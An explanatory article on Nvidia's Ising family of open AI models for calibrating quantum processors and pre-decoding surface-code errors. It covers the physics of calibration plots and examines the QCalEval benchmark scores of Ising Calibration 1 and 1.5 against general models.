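# Nvidia Ising: open AI models for calibrating quantum processors and correcting their errors

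## Why quantum processors need tuning and error correction, and what Nvidia released

Nvidia Ising is a family of open AI models for building and running quantum computers. Nvidia, which makes the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run much of the world's AI, released the first of them on 14 April 2026, World Quantum Day. The models are neural networks that run on GPUs rather than on quantum hardware. One reads the plots that physicists make while tuning a quantum processor. The others help a conventional computer identify errors in the processor quickly enough for the answer to be useful.

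### Qubits, noise and drift

A conventional computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, physical systems that can be in state 0, state 1, or a blend of the two called a superposition, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring a qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the superposition. The numbers a and b also have a relative phase, which this measurement does not reveal. Quantum algorithms depend on phase because they use it to reinforce right answers and cancel wrong ones.

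Many physical systems can serve as qubits. In its technical launch post, Nvidia listed superconducting circuits, quantum dots (tiny semiconductor traps for single electrons), ions, neutral atoms and electrons on helium among the types whose makers contributed to its training data. The chip or device that holds the qubits is called a quantum processing unit, or QPU.

All of these are fragile. Heat, stray electric and magnetic fields, material defects, neighbouring qubits and the control signals themselves can all shift a and b or scramble their phase. Physicists call these disturbances noise. Conventional chips suffer from noise too, but a transistor circuit removes a small disturbance by pushing the voltage back to the nearer of two valid values. This doesn't work for a qubit because every blend of 0 and 1 is a valid state, so small disturbances accumulate.

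Shielding can protect a qubit only partly, because the operator still has to send signals to it. These signals are microwaves or laser light, depending on the hardware, and they have to be very exact. To flip a superconducting qubit from 0 to 1, for instance, the control electronics send a microwave pulse of a particular frequency, strength and length. If the pulse is 2% too strong, the flip overshoots by 2% of a half-turn, and a measurement then gives the wrong answer with probability sin²(0.01π), or about one in a thousand.

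The right strength also changes over time. Electronics warm up, lasers wander, and microscopic defects in a chip switch between configurations, shifting the frequency of a nearby qubit. This slow change is called drift, and it may make a correct setting wrong within a day, or even within hours.

According to Nvidia, the best quantum processors make roughly one error in every thousand operations, while useful scientific and commercial work requires one in a trillion or better, a rate about a billion times lower. Both figures are round numbers, and the required rate depends on the length of the program. The current error rate limits even short programs. If each operation fails independently with probability p, a program of n operations finishes without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At one error in a thousand, a program of 1,000 operations finishes without an error 37% of the time, and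 a program of 10,000 operations does so about once in 22,000 attempts. At one in a trillion, even a program of a billion operations finishes without an error 99.9% of the time.

### Lowering the error rate, and repairing what is left

Calibration aims to lower the error rate itself. A physicist runs a test experiment, plots the result, judges whether the experiment worked, reads a number off the plot, changes a setting and moves on to the next test. To find the right strength for the flip pulse, the physicist sends pulses of increasing strength, plots how often the qubit ends up as 1, and picks the strength at the top of the curve. The physicist then tunes the pulse frequency, the readout and the operations that couple pairs of qubits. Retuning one setting can spoil another, and the work never finishes because of drift. Calibrating a large QPU produces many of these plots, and somebody has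 to decide whether each one shows a clean oscillation or just noise with a curve fitted to it.

Tuning alone cannot reduce errors by a factor of a billion, because heat, stray fields and defects still cause errors even when the settings are perfect. The rest of the reduction has to come from quantum error correction, which assumes that errors will happen and corrects them while the program runs.

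Error correction works through redundancy. The Quantum Insider's *NVIDIA Says AI Decoder Achieved up to 347 X Cut* (2026) explains that it encodes a single logical qubit across many physical qubits, and that its success is measured by the logical error rate, which is how often the encoded qubit is still wrong after correction.

A simple code with ordinary bits shows how error correction works. It stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, then checks whether the first and second bits agree and whether the second and third bits agree. If only the first check fails, the first bit has flipped. If only the second fails, the third bit has flipped. If both fail, the middle bit has flipped. The checks never reveal whether the stored value is 0 or 1. A quantum code needs this property because measuring the stored value would destroy the superposition. The results of the checks are called the syndrome, and the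 program that infers a correction from the syndrome is called the decoder, which runs on a classical computer.

The toy code fails when two or more of the three bits flip, because the comparisons then point to the wrong repair. If each bit flips with probability p, the probability of failure is about 3p², so an error rate of one in a thousand becomes three in a million. Adding copies lowers the failure rate very quickly. With nine copies, the code fails only if at least five flip, and at p = 1/1,000 the chance of that is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is less than one in a trillion.

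Real quantum codes need far more than nine physical qubits to achieve this. Qubits suffer phase errors as well as flips, and the comparisons are themselves noisy and can indicate an error where there is none, so the hardware has to repeat them many times. But the same principle applies, and it is why people think a billionfold improvement is attainable.

This is also why error correction depends on good calibration. In the nine-copy example, a tenfold rise in the physical error rate, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, raises the code's failure rate about 100,000-fold, to roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Real codes also have a threshold, a physical error rate above which adding more qubits makes the logical qubit worse, because the extra hardware introduces more errors than the code can remove. Below that threshold, better tuning therefore reduces the logical error rate by a larger factor than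 the physical one, while a badly tuned QPU may get no benefit from its code.

The decoder also has to be fast, because new errors keep arriving while it works. In a 2 December post on decoding hardware, Nvidia (2026) put the response time needed for real-time decoding at around 10 microseconds. A calibration model, by contrast, is still useful if it takes several seconds to read a plot. This difference in speed requirements largely explains why the Ising models for calibration and decoding are so unlike each other.

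Nvidia's launch post called AI "the most promising path to closing that gap at scale". Nvidia sells GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in that claim, and most of the factor of a billion comes from the code and from having enough good qubits to run it. AI can plausibly help keep the physical error rate low with less human labour, and help the decoder work faster and make fewer mistakes. Both would be significant improvements if they work. Sam Stanwyck, Nvidia's director of quantum product, made a narrower case at a press briefing, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia unveils Ising AI models for quantum error correction and calibration* (2026). He said the company began with decoding and calibration because they address the most immediate obstacles to larger machines, and because both are "AI-shaped workloads". Nvidia expects AI to help build and optimise quantum circuits later on.

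### What came out on 14 April 2026

Nvidia's launch announcement (2026) called Ising "the world's first family of open source quantum AI models". The release included three trained models and a good deal of supporting material.

Ising Calibration 1 is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It has 35 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A user gives it the plot from a calibration experiment along with a question, and it describes the plot, judges whether the experiment succeeded and suggests what to do next. Nvidia intends it to work inside an AI agent, a program that acts on those answers by changing settings and running the next experiment. Nvidia's announcement described agents that automate continuous calibration, but the model's documentation, *ising-calibration-1-35b-a3b* (2026), advises that experts in the field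 should validate its outputs before anyone acts on its conclusions.

The other two models, Ising Decoder SurfaceCode 1 Fast and Ising Decoder SurfaceCode 1 Accurate, are for the surface code, an error-correcting code that lays physical qubits out on a flat grid. Both are small convolutional neural networks, which scan their input for local patterns, in this case across the two dimensions of the grid and time. Fast has about 912,000 parameters and Accurate about 1.79 million. In its technical post, Nvidia called them pre-decoders, meaning that they correct local errors and pass what remains to a conventional decoder, such as the open-source program PyMatching, for the final decision. In the announcement, Nvidia said a little loosely that the models perform real-time decoding.

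The calibration model has about 38,000 times as many parameters as the Fast decoder. The models form a family because they serve the same customers, people trying to get a QPU working, rather than because they share technology.

That customer also explains much of the supporting material. Every QPU has its own noise, so a model that suits one may need adapting for the next, and hardware companies do not like to send measurements of their unreleased chips to somebody else's servers. Nvidia's answer was to let users download the models, adapt them and run them on their own machines. The package included:

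- a training framework for the decoders, in which the user specifies the noise and the size of the network, and the software simulates errors and trains a new pre-decoder on them
- QCalEval, a benchmark of 243 calibration samples for testing vision-language models, which Nvidia built with partners because no standard test existed
- recipes for fine-tuning the calibration model (training it further on a laboratory's own data) and for quantising models, which means storing their numbers at lower precision so that they need less memory and run faster
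- a blueprint for a calibration agent, and a worked example of a pre-decoder running in real time together with PyMatching
- a ready-to-deploy version of the calibration model, and a hosted one for those who would rather not run it themselves

The benchmark came with a paper of the same date, *QCalEval* (2026), whose authors include Giulia Semeghini of Harvard and Krysta Svore of Nvidia. On launch day, Nvidia also released the software needed to connect the decoders to working machines. Its *CUDA-Q QEC 0.6 Enables Real-Time QEC with NVQLink* (2026) describes a new version of the company's error-correction library, in which the pre-decoder makes a quick first pass and forwards the remaining cases to the full decoder.

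Nvidia said that it was providing training data along with the workflows. Its landing page for the Ising family on GitHub, a code-sharing site, listed only one dataset, QCalEval, and labelled it an evaluation dataset. A laboratory can use it to test a calibration model, but not to retrain Ising Calibration 1 from scratch. The decoders have little need for a published dataset because the framework generates their training data as it runs.

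Nvidia named Ising after the Ising model, a mathematical model that physicists first used to study magnets, because it "dramatically simplified the understanding of complex physical systems". The model describes a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1) and each influencing its neighbours. In the simplest version the energy is E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ, where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a positive constant, so neighbours that agree lower the energy. On a flat grid, this rule alone produces a sharp transition in which most of the spins line up when the system cools past a critical temperature. The name is only a tribute, as Nvidia's networks do not simulate spins and are unrelated to "Ising machines", an older term for hardware that solves optimisation problems by seeking low-energy arrangements of spins.

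Nvidia's announcement led with two performance claims, which later sections examine. It said that agents using its calibration model would cut calibration time "from days to hours", but did not name a processor or laboratory where this had happened. It also said that its Ising decoding models are "up to 2.5x faster and 3x more accurate than ...", which it called the current open-source industry standard. The speed and accuracy figures are best cases from different models.

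### The main releases up to December 2026

Nvidia added to the family in July. Its own pages do not always agree on the day.

- 14 April 2026: Ising Calibration 1, Ising Decoder SurfaceCode 1 Fast and Ising Decoder SurfaceCode 1 Accurate, with the training framework, the benchmark and the recipes.
- July 2026: Ising Decoder ColorCode 1 Fast, a pre-decoder for colour codes, which are harder to decode than the surface code but make some logical operations easier. The Quantum Insider covered the release on 15 July, while Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-ColorCode-1-Fast Overview* (2026) gives 21 July as the date on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
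- July 2026: Ising Calibration 1.5, a 31-billion-parameter successor to the first calibration model. The interface documentation from Nvidia (2026) dates the preview to 20 July. Nvidia's *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B BF16* (2026) gives 23 July for its appearance in the company's software catalogue, and the blog post introducing it followed on 27 July, according to the index of Nvidia's *Ising* posts.

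In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) listed Ising alongside the company's open models for language, robotics and biology. Nvidia also makes decoders without the Ising name. On 16 November it announced one as an algorithm in CUDA-Q, its software platform for programs that use quantum and classical processors together. Those in its 2 December post run on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips for low-latency AI.

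## How Ising Calibration reads the results of an experiment

A calibration plot records one experiment repeated many times with a setting changed slightly each time. This setting, called the swept variable, usually runs along the horizontal axis, and the vertical axis shows how the qubit responded. Some experiments sweep two settings and produce a heatmap, while others produce a scatter plot of readout signals or a camera image of trapped atoms. According to *QCalEval*, each qubit needs dozens of these experiments, so a chip with a hundred qubits yields thousands of plots.

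### Finding a qubit's frequency

A control pulse flips a qubit cleanly only if the pulse's frequency matches the qubit's. Physicists measure the mismatch with a Ramsey experiment. The control electronics put the qubit in state 0 and apply half a flip, which leaves it in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. They wait for a delay τ, apply another half-flip and measure the qubit. After many runs at the same delay, physicists plot the fraction that ended in 1, then change the delay (the swept variable) and repeat the process.

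If the frequencies match exactly, the two half-flips add up to a whole one, and the qubit ends in 1 whatever the delay. If they differ by an amount Δ, which physicists call the detuning, the phase of the superposition turns Δ times per second during the wait. After half a turn the second pulse cancels the first, and the qubit ends in 0. After a whole turn it ends in 1 again. The plot therefore shows a wave that gradually dies away:

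P(1) = ½ [1 + e^(−τ/T₂*) cos(2πΔτ)]

T₂* is the time that noise takes to shrink the wave to about 37% of its original height.

A good plot shows clear oscillations, with enough points to trace each one. The physicist reads off Δ and corrects the pulse frequency. A cosine looks the same for positive and negative Δ, so physicists usually add an offset. Suppose they set the pulse 0.5 MHz below their estimate of the qubit's frequency, and the wave oscillates at 0.53 MHz. The qubit's frequency is then 0.03 MHz higher than they thought, and they raise their setting by that amount.

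*QCalEval* lists four ways for this experiment to fail. With no detuning, there is no wave to measure, so the physicist adds an offset. With too few oscillations, the sweep ended too early, so the physicist extends it to longer delays. With too many, the points are too sparse to follow the wave and a fast oscillation can look like a slow one, so the physicist shortens the sweep or reduces the offset.

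The remaining failure is beating, where the wave shrinks, grows and shrinks again. It occurs when the qubit spends some runs at a frequency f₁ and others at f₂. The plot then shows the average of two waves:

½ [cos(2πf₁τ) + cos(2πf₂τ)] = cos(2πf̄τ) cos(π(f₁ − f₂)τ)

Here f̄ is the mean of the two frequencies. If they are 0.68 and 0.72 MHz, the oscillation disappears at 12.5 microseconds and returns to full height at 25, apart from the ordinary decay. The switching defects that contribute to drift can cause this pattern. So can crosstalk, in which the state of a neighbouring qubit shifts the frequency of the one under test. *Optimal Calibration of Qubit Detuning and Crosstalk* (Shnaiderov, Ben Dov and colleagues, 2026) describes crosstalk as a key challenge in calibrating physical qubits. No single pulse frequency is right for a qubit that alternates between two, so the physicist has to find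 the cause before adjusting anything.

### Fitting a formula to the data

The standard way to get Δ from the data is to fit the formula. A program tries different values of Δ and T₂* and keeps those that bring the curve closest to the points, usually by minimising

χ² = Σ (yᵢ − P(τᵢ))² / σᵢ²

where yᵢ is a measured value and σᵢ its uncertainty. This is fast and cheap, and on good data it finds a frequency far more precisely than anyone could by looking at a picture. Automated calibration does not require a language model either. Q-CTRL's *How to automate calibration of control hardware*, a guide from a company that makes quantum control software, begins with a rough measurement of how quickly pulses turn a qubit on an IBM machine, then uses automated optimisation to refine the operation.

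But a fitting program returns its best-fit values even when the formula is wrong, which *QCalEval* describes as failing silently. If it fits one decaying wave to a beating plot, it may treat the first fading of the beat as decay. It then reports a T₂* that is too short and a single frequency for a qubit that has two. An agent or a physicist may copy both numbers into the control system.

A starker example in the benchmark comes from a DRAG calibration, in which the physicist adjusts the shape of a pulse so that it does not push the qubit into energy levels above 1. The analysis fits two straight lines, and the best setting is where they cross. In one sample the data are pure scatter and both fitted lines are almost flat, so their crossing at around −0.012 has no physical meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nevertheless reported it as the optimum and described the experiment as successful.

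Physicists check for bad fits using χ² and the residuals, which are the gaps between the points and the curve. A single wave fitted to a beating plot leaves residuals that oscillate, and a programmer who expects beating can add a second frequency to the formula. *QCalEval* acknowledges such checks and presents vision-language models as a complement to fitting. It argues that a model trained on many kinds of failure can catch some that no single formula anticipates. Working from images also avoids the need to write new software for each laboratory's data format, since every laboratory draws plots. However, reading a plot is less precise than fitting the data, because the image contains less information than the numbers behind it.

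### Six questions about one plot

*QCalEval* divides the reading of a plot into six questions, and Nvidia trained Ising Calibration to answer them. Every prompt except the one asking for a description includes a short background text. This text explains what the experiment measures, what a good result looks like and, if the answer is a label, which labels are allowed.

One of the benchmark's samples is a beating Ramsey experiment with two images, one of the wave and one of its frequency spectrum. The paper's walkthrough of this sample uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, rather than Ising Calibration.

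| Question | Form of the answer | Right answer for the beating plot | Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | Structured text giving plot type, axes and main features | A wave whose height shrinks and grows, and a spectrum with a dominant peak | Correct |
| 2. Outcome | Expected behaviour, suboptimal parameters, anomalous behaviour or apparatus issue | Anomalous behaviour | Expected behaviour |
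| 3. Scientific meaning | Free text on what the pattern implies, whether the sweep was adequate and what to do next | Two nearby frequencies are present, and their cause needs investigating before anyone retunes the pulse | Clear oscillations with one unambiguous frequency |
| 4. Fit reliability | Reliable, unreliable or no fit | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| 5. Parameters | Structured text giving the physical quantities | T₂* and detuning unreliable; 18 oscillations | T₂* of 15.7 microseconds; detuning of 0.703 MHz; 17 oscillations |
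| 6. Diagnosis | A status code specific to the experiment, with a corrective action where needed | Beating | Success |

The outcome and diagnosis questions overlap on purpose. The four outcome labels are the same for every experiment, while the diagnosis codes are specific enough to act on. In another sample, a heatmap of a tunable coupler (a component that switches the interaction between qubits on and off) shows clean data with a badly placed curve drawn over it. The right code is "poor fit", so it makes sense to refit the existing data rather than repeat the measurement.

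Gemini gave contradictory answers about the beating plot. It rated the fit unreliable, but then copied the fitted values printed on the plot and gave a diagnosis of success. Such contradictions are possible because each question goes to the model in a separate conversation. Software that used only the diagnosis would have retuned the qubit with a bad number, so it makes sense to check the fit-reliability answer before using any parameters.

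The fixed lists of answers also weaken the case for using these models to catch unexpected failures. An unlisted fault has no diagnosis code, so the model can report it only as "anomalous behaviour" or describe it in the free-text answer.

Users can also ask other questions. In a sample request from Nvidia, a physicist uploads a resonator spectroscopy plot, which shows how a chip responds to different probe frequencies, and asks a numbered list of questions in plain English.

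### How Nvidia built the first version

Nvidia made Ising Calibration 1 by taking Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training it further on calibration plots.

The base model is a mixture of experts. In a "dense" neural network, every parameter helps process every token (a fragment of a word or a patch of an image). In a mixture of experts, many layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to Nvidia, the model has 256 experts, with eight active at a time. Including the parts of the network that always run, about 3 billion of the 35 billion parameters work on any one token. Training shapes the router's choices, and nobody assigns the experts subjects, so there is no quantum physics expert among them.

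This design reduces computation but not memory use, because the model may use any expert for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone occupy about 70 gigabytes. Nvidia tested the model on two GPUs with 48 gigabytes each.

The further training was supervised fine-tuning. The developers show the model a question x together with a good answer y, and adjust its parameters to make that answer more likely, one token at a time. In symbols, they minimise

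L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

over all the tokens of all the answers. Nvidia left the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model, as Alibaba had trained it. The fine-tuning could therefore change what the model concluded from the visual features, but not how the encoder extracted them.

### Synthetic plots modelled on real ones

According to *QCalEval*, the developers studied partners' measurements to create synthetic training data. For each kind of experiment, they wrote a simulator that reproduced the look of the plots and the underlying physics, including the various failures. Each simulated plot came with its correct diagnosis and true parameter values. A much larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, then turned these facts into answers written in the style of an expert. This is how Nvidia's April post can describe the model as "built on real QPU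 data provided by partners and collaborators" while the model's documentation lists the training data as synthetic.

One partner, Northwestern University, measured superconducting qubits for a month at a site 107 metres underground at Fermilab, a US national laboratory. Its researchers were looking for charge jumps, sudden changes in the electric charge near a qubit, which appear as breaks in an otherwise regular striped pattern. Northwestern says the data helped train Ising. By the paper's account, that means they informed a simulator, since the training set contained only synthetic images. The benchmark included the measurements themselves, along with simulated scans for conditions such as a clean scan without jumps, which was rare underground.

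Other contributors include the hardware companies IQM, Infleqtion and EeroQ, as well as Harvard, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, all of which have staff among the paper's authors. Conductor Quantum, which makes software for controlling quantum processors, says in *NVIDIA Ising Calibration* that it contributed to both the model and the benchmark.

Simulation lets the developers generate as many failures as they want, each with a known correct answer. But a simulator produces only the failures its programmers thought to include, so it is again uncertain how the model will handle an unfamiliar one.

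The training covered the benchmark's 22 types of experiment, of which 15 are for superconducting qubits, six for neutral atoms and one for electrons on helium. Nvidia also has partners working on ions and quantum dots, but the paper lists no experiments for either. A trapped-ion laboratory would probably need to do some fine-tuning of its own.

### Choosing a training recipe

Before training the full model, the developers used a smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters), to compare ways of combining two kinds of training data. A zero-shot question contains a single new plot and no solved examples. An in-context question also includes solved examples before the new plot. For free-text and diagnosis questions, there is one example of each possible scenario, such as a success, a beating plot and a sweep that ended too early. For parameter extraction, there is only one example.

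The developers generated 25,800 zero-shot and 12,900 in-context question pairs from nine types of experiment, then tested the trained model on types it had not seen in this training. This is a harder test than testing it on a random selection of held-back plots, because the model cannot score well just by recognising near-copies of its training images. The developers tried five training recipes, each at four learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each training step), and reported the best result for each recipe. Scores are out of 100.

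| Recipe | Zero-shot: average | Zero-shot: fit reliability | Zero-shot: diagnosis | With examples: scientific meaning | With examples: parameters | With examples: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.6 | 28.6 | 61.1 | 27.1 | 76.0 | 37.3 |
| Zero-shot only | 61.6 | 55.6 | 70.6 | 23.3 | 76.7 | 42.1 |
| In-context only | 55.6 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 23.9 | 84.3 | 32.5 |
| Both mixed together | 58.2 | 34.9 | 62.7 | 17.6 | 70.2 | 38.9 |
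| In-context, then zero-shot | 62.2 | 58.7 | 65.9 | 24.1 | 77.4 | 38.1 |
| Zero-shot, then in-context | 61.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 16.3 | 67.8 | 36.5 |

All five recipes raised the zero-shot average, which is good evidence that training on some experiments helps with others. Judging fits improved the most, from 28.6 to about 60 with either sequential recipe.

Before any fine-tuning, adding solved examples to the prompt cut this model's diagnosis score from 61.1 to 37.3. Fine-tuning barely changed that. On the free-text question about scientific meaning, every fine-tuning recipe left the model below its starting score of 27.1. *QCalEval* suggests that progress on this question may need other methods, such as reinforcement learning from expert feedback, in which experts' ratings of the answers guide the training.

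Nvidia chose to train on in-context questions first and zero-shot questions second. The zero-shot averages alone hardly justify this choice, since 62.2, 61.6 and 61.4 are close enough for a handful of answers to change the ranking. The stronger evidence is that this order scored higher than the reverse on all three questions when the prompt contained examples. The developers' hypothesis, which they did not test, is that a model trained first on single plots learns to ignore everything else in the prompt, and later training does not correct this.

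For Ising Calibration 1, they used 23,800 in-context pairs followed by 48,700 zero-shot pairs, going through each set once. They halved the learning rate for the second stage to avoid erasing what the model had learned in the first. With 128 pairs in each batch, the two stages took fewer than 600 updates of the model's parameters, a small addition to Alibaba's original training.

Unlike the 9-billion-parameter models, the released model was trained on all 22 types of experiment. Its training set included none of the benchmark images, so its benchmark scores measure how well it reads new plots from familiar types of experiment. The smaller study, which used the 9-billion-parameter models, is better evidence of how well a model reads plots from unfamiliar types.

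### Version 1.5

Nvidia released Ising Calibration 1.5 in July 2026, replacing the base model with Gemma 4 31B, an open vision-language model from Google. Nvidia's documentation lists the same amounts of synthetic training data as before, with 23,800 in-context and 48,700 zero-shot entries. The base model therefore seems to be the main difference between the versions.

*QCalEval* contains a likely reason for the switch from Qwen to Gemma. Adding solved examples to the prompt made every Qwen model in the comparison worse at diagnosis, and fine-tuning had not fixed this weakness. Gemma 4 31B was the only open model to benefit from the examples about as much as the leading closed ones. Version 1.5 still has difficulty with free-text reasoning, however. With examples in the prompt, it scores 71.7 on scientific meaning, compared with 80.6 for Gemma without Nvidia's training.

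Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, so it uses all 31 billion parameters for every token. Version 1.5 occupies 11.4% less memory than version 1, the reduction Nvidia advertises, but it needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token because version 1 used only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

Nvidia also released a version that stores the parameters in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, instead of the usual 16 bits. This shrinks them from about 62 gigabytes to about 16, plus some overhead. According to Nvidia, the compressed model is only slightly less accurate and runs on a single gaming GPU or on a DGX Spark, the company's small desktop computer, so a laboratory can keep it next to the instrument.

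Version 1.5 appears to be Nvidia's latest calibration model as of early December 2026.

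## How the calibration models score on the QCalEval benchmark

Nvidia's main evidence for its calibration models is their scores on its own benchmark, QCalEval. The benchmark has 243 samples from 22 families of experiment, such as Ramsey experiments and resonator scans. Each family contains several scenario types, usually one success and a few distinct ways of failing, for a total of 87 types. Simulators produced 186 of the samples, and real quantum hardware produced the other 57.

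*QCalEval* reports results for 18 models: Ising Calibration 1, seven closed models and ten other open ones. Each model answered all six questions about every sample, giving 1,458 answers per model, with no solved examples in the prompt. The models then answered three of the questions again with examples.

### How the scoring works

A program scores four of the questions. On the outcome, fit reliability and diagnosis questions, an answer gets full marks if its label matches the answer key and zero if it doesn't. On the parameters question, the program gives marks for each value that falls within a set tolerance.

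The answers to the other two questions, description and scientific meaning, contain free text, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade them against a short list of key points. The developers average the two scores. For description, half the score comes from a program that checks the plot type and the axes.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the answer key for the benchmark, which they were also tested on. Experts wrote brief notes on each plot, and both models expanded the notes into full answers. Experts then reviewed every case where the two models disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest. If this arrangement biased the scores, it probably favoured those two models, which compete with Ising. A more practical concern is that some of the expanded answers entered the key without expert review.

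### Scores without examples

These are the April zero-shot scores, out of 100, for Ising Calibration 1, its base model and four of the strongest or best-known general models.

| Model | Mean | Description | Scientific meaning | Outcome | Fit reliability | Diagnosis | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising Calibration 1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 67.1 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 88.5 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
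| Gemma 4 31B | 68.8 | 85.6 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.8 | 90.8 | 65.5 | 49.0 | 76.1 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 | 52.7 | 54.7 | 61.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (base model) | 55.5 | 86.8 | 45.7 | 39.9 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 57.8 |

In its April post, Nvidia wrote that Ising Calibration 1 scored 3.27% better on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a relative difference, since Ising's score of 74.7 is 2.4 points, or about 3.3%, higher than Gemini's 72.3. The same calculation gives leads of 10.2% over Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.6% over GPT-5.4, slightly more than the 9.68% and 14.5% Nvidia advertised.

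All of these models describe plots well, and they differ mainly in how well they judge what a plot means. Nvidia's training added only one point to the base model's score for description, but 27 for outcome, 25 for diagnosis and 38 for fit reliability. It helped much less with parameters, where Ising Calibration 1 is nine points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and also behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This weakness may not matter much, because a laboratory that wants numbers from its data should be running a fitting program anyway.

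Part of the improvement in fit reliability comes from correctly classifying plots that have no fitted curve. These make up nearly a third of the samples, and the right answer for them is "no fit". Some models label them unreliable instead, in one case 91% of the time. Ising Calibration 1 never makes this mistake, but neither do Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemma 4 31B.

### How much 243 samples can resolve

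Scores on the label questions convert directly into counts of correct answers. Ising Calibration 1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 163 to 139 on outcome, 220 to 205 on fit reliability, and 183 to 173 on diagnosis. Gemini did better on parameters, by the equivalent of about 22 answers. Over the whole test, Ising led by the equivalent of about 34 answers out of 1,458.

The samples that only one of the two models got right help show whether a lead could be luck. If only Ising was right on b samples and only Gemini on c, Ising's lead is b − c. Two equally good models would typically differ by about √(b + c) by chance.

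*QCalEval* reports totals rather than b and c, but b + c can be roughly estimated by assuming that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. For the outcome question, b + c would then be about 115, and chance would typically produce a lead of about 11. Ising's lead of 24 is a bit more than twice that, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference. For diagnosis, the lead and the typical chance difference are both about 10, so the result is consistent with no difference.

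The models probably fail on many of the same plots, which would make b + c smaller and any given lead more convincing than this estimate suggests. However, the benchmark's 243 samples cover only 87 scenario types, and a model that misses one sample of a type, such as a beating plot, is likely to miss others of that type. If each model always got the samples of a type either all right or all wrong, the test would in effect contain 87 items, and leads due to chance would be about 1.7 times as large.

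Ising Calibration 1 was roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. Its leads of seven points over Claude Opus 4.6 and ten over GPT-5.4 are more reliable, and its 19-point gain over the base model is too large to be due to chance. *Quantum Circuit Vision* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for turning circuit diagrams into code, notes that QCalEval reports no repeated trials with significance testing. *QCalEval* reports that the program-scored results were stable across most repeated runs, but gives no error bars for them.

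A near-tie with Gemini is still a good result for a model that a laboratory can run on two of its own GPUs. But Ising had an advantage because its training covered every family in the test, while Gemini had only the background text in the prompt.

### Scores with solved examples

In the second round, the prompts for scientific meaning, parameters and diagnosis also included solved plots. The developers dropped seven samples that had no others of their type to use as examples, leaving 236.

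Giving the models examples changes their ranking completely. The table includes the scores that Nvidia published for Ising Calibration 1.5 in July. Its second column gives each model's average on the same three questions without examples.

| Model | Mean without examples | Mean with examples | Scientific meaning | Parameters | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 89.8 |
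| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 89.4 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 69.5 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 72.9 | 81.4 |
| Ising Calibration 1 | 67.5 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 59.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51.4 | 43.9 | 33.4 | 64.4 | 33.9 |

Giving the models examples raised the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to about 85. Ising Calibration 1 did much worse with examples, and its diagnosis score fell from 75.3 to 42.4. It was only slightly better than its base model on average and was worse on two of the three questions.

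A laboratory that has run a quantum processor for a year has a large archive of plots, and its physicists know what went wrong in many of them. Without retraining a model, they could easily show it what each known fault looks like on their machine by giving it one plot per fault as an example. With Ising Calibration 1, however, the laboratory would do better to leave the examples out, and would have to fine-tune the model to make use of its archive.

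A laboratory that keeps its data in-house cannot use the closed models, but Gemma 4 31B, also tested in Nvidia's own paper, is open and scored 81.2 with examples. So even in April, such a laboratory had a better option than Nvidia's model if it had a good archive to draw examples from.

The developers also varied the number of examples on four families of experiment. A single example raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's diagnosis score from 44.4 to 82.0, and four more added less than three points. The Qwen model underneath Ising Calibration 1 rose from 23.8 to 46.6 with one example, then fell to 19.6 with five. This fits the developers' view that Qwen models can use one reference image but cannot relate several to a new plot. Some of the one-example gains are suspiciously large. MiniCPM-o-4.5, a small open model, rose from 25.4 to 72.5, which it could have done by copying the example's label if that label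 was often also correct for the new plot.

The parameter question has a similar problem. Its one example always comes from the same scenario type as the new plot. If the new plot shows beating, so does the example, and the example's answer gives the detuning as "unreliable". A laboratory would have to diagnose the new plot before it could choose such an example. The parameter scores with examples are therefore probably higher than the models would achieve in everyday use, but the comparison between models is still fair because they all get the same help.

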